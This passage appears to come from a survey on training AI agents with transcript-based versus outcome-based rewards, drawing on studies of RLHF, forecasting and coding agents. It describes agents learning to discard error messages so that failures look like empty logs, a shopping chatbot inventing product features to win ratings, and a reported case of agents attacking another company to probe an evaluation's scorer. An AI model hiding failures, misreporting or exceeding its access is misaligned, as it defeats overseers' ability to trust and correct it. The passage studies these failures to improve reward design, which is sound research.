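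Often the context gives only partial evidence of which company the agent is dealing with. Suppose an automatic reply with a certain footer appears in 90% of runs at the first company and 10% at the second, and that runs come equally from both. After the footer, an email succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Without it, the probability is 0.35. The agent should therefore email when it sees the footer and leave a voicemail when it doesn't. This policy succeeds 62.5% of the time, compared with 55% for an agent without the clue and 65% for one that knows the company.

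The clue removes three quarters of the loss caused by uncertainty, but one run in ten at the second company also contains the footer, and in those runs the email still wrongly scores higher. The score also depends on how many runs come from each company. If the second company supplied twenty times as many runs as the first, a run with the footer would have only a 31% chance of being from the first company, and voicemail would be the better choice even when the footer appeared. Only a clue that identifies the company with certainty makes the score independent of how common each company is.

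A good score also gives the agent a reason to look for clues. For example, one command may show whether a backup exists. The right decision about deletion depends on this, so an agent that checks first earns a higher average score than one that guesses, provided that checking takes little effort. The objection is therefore strongest when the agent has a tool that makes the relevant fact easy to look up, and weak when the fact leaves no trace until too late, as when a backup exists but won't restore.

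### A score that exists but nobody knows

People who complain that a transcript can't capture an outcome may mean that nobody can compute a suitable score, or that the grader doesn't see the whole transcript, rather than that no suitable score exists. Alice needs to know how reliable the server is and to have a log of what the agent did, and neither makes up for the lack of the other.

To compute $r$, she needs the chance of success after each possible transcript. For the backup server, she could take a thousand unverified runs and count how many sets of photos survived. For more varied tasks, she could train a model to predict the outcome from the transcript. With unlimited data, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is exactly $\mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid h]$. A predictor trained on limited data is, like other learned scores, less reliable on transcripts unlike its training examples.

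Kausik and colleagues give an example of how expensive the search can be. A lock has $H$ digits with $A$ options for each, and only one combination opens it. The reward is easy to state, since it depends on whether the agent entered the right combination. If the agent gets feedback only at the end of each attempt, though, any learning algorithm has a *regret* (its total shortfall compared with the best policy) of at least the order of

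$$\sqrt{A^H\, T}$$

after $T$ attempts. With six digits and ten options, $A^H$ is a million. Leaving out constant factors, the average shortfall per attempt falls to 0.1 only after about a hundred million attempts.

The problem becomes much easier if the lock clicks whenever a digit and all the digits before it are correct. If the clicks are reliable, the agent can find the digits one at a time, in at most 60 tries. Kausik and colleagues show that even when clicks are sometimes too faint to hear, the measure of difficulty in their guarantee falls from at least $A^H - 2$ to $A$, here from at least 999,998 to 10.

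They consider frequent feedback of this sort realistic for tasks such as automated mathematical reasoning. It is less realistic for the backup, where no feedback comes until the customer needs the photos. Alice could pay someone to inspect the server after each upload, but then she would be measuring part of the outcome as well as scoring the transcript.

The lock is a worst case, because a wrong combination gives no hint about the right one. But it shows that a reward can be simple to express and yet hopeless to learn from final results alone.

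### Graders who see only part of the transcript

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when people compare runs after seeing only part of each one. Their evaluator reads a log of each run, forms a belief about the events behind it, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training treats these comparisons as judgments of what really happened, so it optimizes the policy for apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, when Alice wants the policy with the highest true value, $J$.

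In the paper's main example, an agent is supposed to install graphics software. It can try with error messages left visible, try while discarding them, or skip the job. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. If the agent skips the job, or fails while discarding errors, the log is empty.

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed (this and the other numbers here are illustrative, not the paper's). A success is worth 3, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2, and not trying 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try, so she values the log at −0.2.

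| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs openly | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and discards errors | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.2 |

Training on her judgments teaches the agent to discard errors. It would stop doing so only if she thought the probability that an empty log hides a failure was above 50%. Once the agent has learned to discard errors, every empty log does hide a failure, so the correct probability is 100%. If the agent had learned to skip the job instead, the correct probability would be 0%.

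So the value of an empty log depends on the policy, unlike that of a complete transcript. The log leaves out the decision to discard errors, which is an action that affects the world, so the policy no longer cancels out. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment. She could then give correct feedback without looking at anything. They call this case unrealistic, and it is especially so during training, when the policy keeps changing. With a complete transcript, she would need to know only how the environment behaves.

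The evaluator could treat every empty log as a hidden failure. Discarding errors would then score 0.5 on average, less than installing openly. But the same suspicion causes a problem when successful installations also print nothing. In the paper's second example, a software package installs without printing anything, and the agent can add an option that prints a long report, which the evaluator would rather not read. If she doubts that a silent installation worked, the agent learns to print the report every time.

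Theorem 4.5 shows that these two kinds of failure cover all cases in which training settles on the wrong policy, provided that each course of events always produces the same log. Let $\bar{E}^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's runs and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

If the policy that looks best and the one that is best are each suboptimal by the other's measure, the first has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. The evaluator must therefore either overestimate the first policy more than the second, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate it less, which they call *overjustification* because the agent gives up real value to make a better impression. The agent doesn't need any intention to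 deceive, because training selects whatever looks good.

Lang and colleagues tested the two installation examples with a simulated evaluator. In the first, the agent switched between installing openly and discarding errors exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, the predictions failed in only four of the settings. These tests confirm the calculations but give little evidence of how often real evaluators are misled. Lang and colleagues cite two other papers from 2024 as detailed evidence of deceptive behaviour when evaluators have a partial view or too little time: *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues.

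A developer who knows what evaluators believe when they see each log can correct for those beliefs, but only partly. By Theorem 5.2, two reward functions fit even unlimited comparisons equally well if and only if they give every log the same expected value, up to a single additive constant. In the graphics example, a success with errors discarded and a success without produce the same log, so the comparisons determine only a weighted average of their values. A reward model could assign an enormous value to the first, balance it with a low value for the second, and still fit every comparison perfectly.

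These candidates can have different optimal policies, unlike rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four settings where standard training had failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, since the theory predicted that the comparisons were not enough to determine the best policy. They acknowledge that real people don't form beliefs about complete sequences of events, which makes the correction hard to apply outside small examples.

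A more practical option is to inspect some runs fully. Lang and colleagues mention later work by Mallen and Belrose on how to balance a few reliable but laborious judgments against many quick, less reliable ones. If Alice picks the runs to inspect at random and trains only on those, her feedback is correct on average, but she has fewer examples. She also learns how often a run with an empty log has failed under the current policy, which the evaluator didn't know. She has to repeat the inspections as the policy changes.

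Developers sometimes deliberately withhold information from the grader. OpenAI said in September 2026 that during training it hides the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, from automated graders. If a grader rewards reassuring reasoning, the model can learn to write it regardless of what it then does, and people who later check the reasoning for signs of trouble would learn less from it.

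If the task concerns only the outcome and the transcript contains every action that affects it, an ideal grader learns nothing more about the outcome by reading the model's reasoning. The reasoning depends on what the model has already seen and affects the world only through what the model does next. A real grader may still benefit from reading it. For example, if an agent discards error messages with an obscure option in a long command, a grader could easily overlook the option, but the agent might state plainly in its reasoning what the option is for. And if the task concerns the reasoning itself, such as giving an honest account of how the model reached its answer, a grader that never sees the reasoning can't reward the model correctly for it.

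## What has been measured when rewards follow outcomes instead of transcripts

Training on a transcript score can go wrong even when a correct score exists, because the developer rewards something else, such as the user's first impression, or because the grader makes mistakes. Most failures that researchers have found by comparing transcript scores with outcomes have one of these two causes. The experiments give little evidence that any task is impossible to express as a score of the full transcript.

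### Rating advice after seeing the result

A shopper who asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution can rate the advice when the conversation ends or after the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on these two ratings. In its simulated shop, the chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer doesn't see the features, so she has to ask about them before she buys a product or leaves. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 gives 0.67.

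A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. For the immediate ratings, it judged the conversation alone. For the hindsight ratings, it first learned how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues then trained smaller models on these comparisons. For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, the results on a scale from −1 to 1 were:

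| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcome simulated by the 7B model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to invent features. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but this chatbot claimed that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

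In this experiment, a model simulates the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence it. If the simulator uses the product's features and never reads the conversation, a false claim doesn't change the result. The last row of the table supports their argument, since even the weaker simulator led to positive utility. But the chatbot can still learn to give bad advice from the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that cheap laptops break, the chatbot will learn to steer customers away from them.

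Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Feedback used in training | First rating | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
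| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one served its customers much worse. This is good evidence that immediate satisfaction was a poor reward in this shop. But the study was artificial, because it used fictional products and prewritten chatbot answers. People who bought nothing also received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't reflect having missed a suitable product.

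A grader could have caught the false claims without waiting for a purchase, because the full transcript contains both the chatbot's claims and the table of features it was given. The immediate ratings failed because the customer saw only her side of the conversation, much like the evaluator who saw an empty installation log.

Consequences that take longer to appear are harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues bound the error from showing the evaluator only the first $N$ steps after a conversation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

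$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Bringing this below 0.05 takes about 50 steps with a discount of 0.9 and about 750 with a discount of 0.99. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first day, but the value of a course may depend on how the student's career turns out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of cause and effect.

### Judging a reply by the conversation that follows

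Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The model can guess the missing details and write the code, or it can ask about them first. A grader who sees only the model's first reply will probably prefer the code, even if the guesses are wrong.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by the conversations that follow it. If $h$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $f$ is the rest, and $g$ is the user's goal, the reward is

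$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, f \mid g)\big].$$

The final score $R^*$ is a measure of how well the result matches a reference solution, plus a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. A language model simulates the user, because asking real people to continue every conversation would be too expensive. To save computation, the simulation covers only the next few turns.

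Wu and colleagues applied several rewards to the two replies in the file example, one containing code and the other a question. A judge of immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A check against the reference solution gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Under the reward that accounted for later turns, the question scored much higher, and it later led to a correct program.

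They trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward and compared it with the original model and with a version prompted to ask questions. These are the results for their variant that trains on preferences between replies while simulating new conversations:

| Task | Original model | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code (% passing tests) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
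| Mathematics (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper reports a relative gain of 18.5% over the prompted model, but the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained models with three rewards based only on the immediate reply. Training with the forward-looking reward gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interaction ratings than training with those three. This comparison is more informative than the table, because the prompted model in the table had no further training.

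All these tests used GPT-4o-mini as a simulated user, so the study with 201 people is important. Each participant wrote a document with one of the models over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. But the training may also encourage unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

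These results don't show a limit on transcript scores, because $R^*$ is computed from the completed conversation, along with the goal and the reference solution. Once the simulated user and the model's later behaviour are fixed, its average over continuations depends only on the conversation so far and the goal. The simpler rewards did worse because they didn't include anything after the first reply.

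### Forecasts scored against real events

A forecasting model can learn from real outcomes instead of simulated ones. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, a 14-billion-parameter model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen. The reward was $-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

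If the event has a true chance $q$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(p-y)^2\big] = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model does best by answering $q$. For an event with a 70% chance, the answer 0.7 earns −0.21 on average and the answer 1 earns −0.30. If the model instead earned 1 for naming the more likely side, both answers would earn the same. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also points out that rewards for correctness alone don't penalise overconfidence.

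Although the outcome is not in the transcript, the formula above scores the transcript and ranks all policies correctly, as expected from the conditional-expectation argument. But to compute this score, a developer would need to know $q$, the chance of the event given the headlines, which is what the model is supposed to learn. The developer can use outcomes instead, because each outcome is a noisy estimate of $q$ that is right on average.

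Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates fell after the last training question had resolved. They measured the Brier score, which is the average of $(p-y)^2$. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| With 100,000 further questions and seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
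| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Market price | 0.151 |

Training on outcomes clearly improved the small model, which ended up outperforming a much larger one but still did much worse than the market. The best result also relied on machine-generated questions and on combining several forecasts. Turtel and colleagues didn't train a version on a judge's score of the reasoning, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on outcomes works better than training on transcript scores.

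### A correct reward that still taught overconfidence

When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. The reward was correct, but GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which removed information about how large the mistakes were.

To illustrate with numbers that aren't from the paper, take an event with a 90% chance and two sampled forecasts, 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 gets 0.01 more reward than the other. If it doesn't, the forecast of 1 gets 0.19 less. On average, the correct forecast of 0.9 gets 0.01 more. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equally large, so the algorithm pushes the model towards 1 nine times out of ten. In the paper, only 7.9% of the forecasts were in the extreme ranges without the division.

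The version without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer or produced gibberish. Turtel and colleagues subtracted points for such text and for missing explanations. These penalties had to be based on the transcript, because the outcome depends only on the event and the reward only on the final number.

They also used each question only once. When a model saw the same questions again, it learned what had happened instead of how to forecast. A mathematics problem can appear several times in training because its answer follows from the problem, but headlines are only evidence of how likely an event is.

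### Learning from events that have not happened yet

Turtel and colleagues gave their model headlines they had already collected, so it never learned to search for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), an agent also learns to search. Its reward is one minus the squared error on questions that had already resolved by the time of training. Every test question resolved after all the training questions.

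In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on events that had not yet happened. Every evening at eight, the agent received 500 questions about the next day, searched the web and gave its probabilities. The system saved these runs, and the following evening it looked up the results, calculated the rewards and updated the model.

Han and colleagues trained three open models of three to eight billion parameters this way for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. The later versions generally forecast better and had better-calibrated probabilities, which shows that training on delayed real-world results is feasible, at least when the delay is a day. The experiment had no control group trained on another reward. The agents could also read prediction markets while they searched, so part of the gain may come from learning to look up the odds.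 Han and colleagues say the effect of market information still needs systematic study.

The system also discarded questions that had no usable answer when it checked, about 36% of them on average. This biases the remaining sample if the missing answers differ from the rest. Suppose each question asks whether an event will happen within a year, and each event has a 20% chance. After a month, only the questions whose events have already happened are resolved, because a "no" isn't certain until the year is over. A model trained on these alone would learn to answer "yes" every time.

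Turtel and colleagues protected their test set against this bias by including only questions whose original closing date had passed when they built the set. One-day questions largely avoid the bias, though postponed and cancelled events still drop out. Longer tasks are more exposed to it. If an agent's advice takes a year to succeed but can fail within a week, a developer who trains every month will mostly see the failures.

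*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids waiting for outcomes by using the current market price as the right answer. The price is an estimate of $q$ that is available immediately and is much less noisy than a single yes or no. A model trained this way learns to reproduce the market, including its mistakes. Matching the market is still ambitious for a small model, since the market was far more accurate than any model Turtel and colleagues tested.

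### A forecasting reward that ignores the outcome

Han and colleagues believe that forecasting agents should learn from outcomes, because a reward for good process may not match the true objective. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, take nearly the opposite view. They object that outcomes are slow and noisy, and that a lucky guess earns as much reward as a well-supported forecast.

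Their agent divides its research into segments. At the end of each segment, it replaces the raw search results with a summary of the evidence and its current probabilities. Another language model, GLM-5.2, reads each segment and scores the searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the probabilities and the summary. The reward is the average of these scores, between 0 and 1, or −1 for a serious fault such as an invented fact. The scoring never uses the actual outcome.

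Chai and colleagues started from a 35-billion-parameter model that had already learned to work in this way from examples. They trained one version with PPO and another with GRPO, then tested both on real events. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket questions (126) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After PPO on the rubric | 0.151 | 0.147 |
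| After GRPO on the rubric | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |

So a score based only on the transcript can improve forecasts of events outside it. This is the best evidence here that developers don't always need outcomes, but the results are uneven. The GRPO version barely improved on the Polymarket questions. On a third benchmark, FutureX, the GRPO version did better than the model before reinforcement learning, but the PPO version did not. The main comparison also omits an obvious alternative, the same model trained on outcomes.

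Chai and colleagues support the rubric with an analysis of 150 runs on 30 questions. Runs with reasoning errors predicted the right result about as often as runs without them, so they conclude that outcomes can't reveal the errors. But if such errors made no difference to accuracy on average, correcting them wouldn't make forecasts more accurate. Thirty questions may be too few to show a difference. Counting right and wrong predictions also ignores the probabilities, so an error that turned a justified 60% into 95% would go unnoticed whenever the event happened.

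They also prove that a *calibrated* rubric gives the same average update as the final reward, with less noise. A rubric is calibrated if its score for each segment equals the expected final reward given everything up to the end of that segment. This result applies the earlier conditional-expectation argument to part of a run. The actual rubric gives points for reliable sources and for considering competing scenarios, and no step in training makes those points match the expected reward. A well-researched forecast with a poor probability could still score highly. A developer could test whether the rubric is close enough to calibrated by comparing its scores with outcomes on resolved questions.

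### Learned graders and checks on the environment

Researchers can test directly whether a grader recognises a tool-using agent's success from the transcript. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt nine kinds of task, including web shopping, household chores in a simulated home, text games and database queries. The model produced five complete runs for each task, a grader chose one, and the environment scored the chosen run.

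One grader was an ordinary Llama model of the same size, prompted to judge the runs. Xia and colleagues trained another grader on outcomes. They explored three of the tasks, recorded the environment's final scores, and trained the model to predict the expected score from a partial run.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single run, always taking the likeliest output | 52.7 |
| Best of five, chosen by the prompted judge | 52.1 |
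| Best of five, chosen by the grader trained on outcomes | 61.5 |

Both graders read only the transcripts when they choose, so the transcripts must have contained enough evidence to pick better runs. The prompted judge failed to use that evidence, and training a grader on outcomes reduced this error. The trained grader also helped on some tasks whose outcomes it had never seen. In a simulated grid world that wasn't part of its training, its choices scored 70.6, compared with 52.1 for the single run.

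The prompted judge's weakness varied by task. On database and information queries it scored 83.1, slightly above the trained grader's 82.1, but on simulated science experiments it scored 29.3, well below the trained grader's 50.1. The overall figure doesn't prove that the judge chose worse than chance, because randomly sampled runs may be worse on average than a run that always takes the most likely output. It is also weak evidence of how the much stronger models now available to developers would perform as judges. The experiment used the graders' scores only to select finished runs. Training on those scores would have exploited the graders' mistakes more.

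Checking the environment's state avoids having to infer success from text. τ-bench, for example, requires the whole final database to match the target, so its check can catch unintended changes as well as missing ones. If an agent processes the right return but also cancels another order, the run fails, whereas a check of the return alone would pass it. The same strictness can also reject a good run if two different final databases would satisfy the customer but the designer has listed only one.

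Checking the environment also doesn't guarantee that an agent will focus on the task. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked another company during an evaluation mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### What passing tests missed

Huang and colleagues' work on software agents shows that relying on outcomes alone can hide differences in how well an agent worked. Unit tests reward clean and messy successes equally, and they give zero to an agent that carefully reproduces the bug, writes tests and then makes a small mistake at the end. Huang and colleagues therefore had a second model choose between possible actions, or stretches of several actions, using a rubric that covers following a workflow, gaining useful information, planning and avoiding errors.

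They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to imitate the successful runs and tested it on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified:

| Training runs | Bugs fixed | Runs with avoidable errors | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by tests alone | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Rubric, three possible actions per turn | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Rubric, five possible actions per turn | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
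| Rubric, three stretches of five actions | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

The model fixed 28.0% of the bugs before this training. With 500 test problems, the standard error of a difference between two success rates is roughly three points, so the gain from three actions per turn could be chance. The six-point gain from five actions is more convincing. The rubric also changed the agent's behaviour as intended, raising the share of runs in which it executed tests from 81.7% to between 86.9% and 89.6%, depending on the version.

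But the second model's prompt included the correct fix for each bug as well as the rubric and the transcript, so it could favour actions that moved towards the right file. Huang and colleagues say that seeing the fix helped it recognise useful steps. They didn't test the model with the fix but no rubric, or with the rubric but no fix, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from better working habits and how much from knowing the answer.

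A further experiment used a stronger starting model, which already fixed 48.0% of the bugs. It fixed 46.8% after training on runs selected by tests alone and 50.6% after training on runs selected with the rubric. The average number of turns fell from 44.8 to 41.8, but avoidable errors didn't become less common (15.4% of runs with tests alone and 15.8% with the rubric). The second model fixed only 43% of the bugs on its own, so a weaker model with access to the right answer can apparently still guide a stronger one.

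A reward based only on tests of the final code can't favor a clean run over a messy one that produces the same code. For example, it can't distinguish an agent that asked permission before deleting a file from one that didn't. A developer can remove this limit by basing the reward on the transcript as well as the tests.
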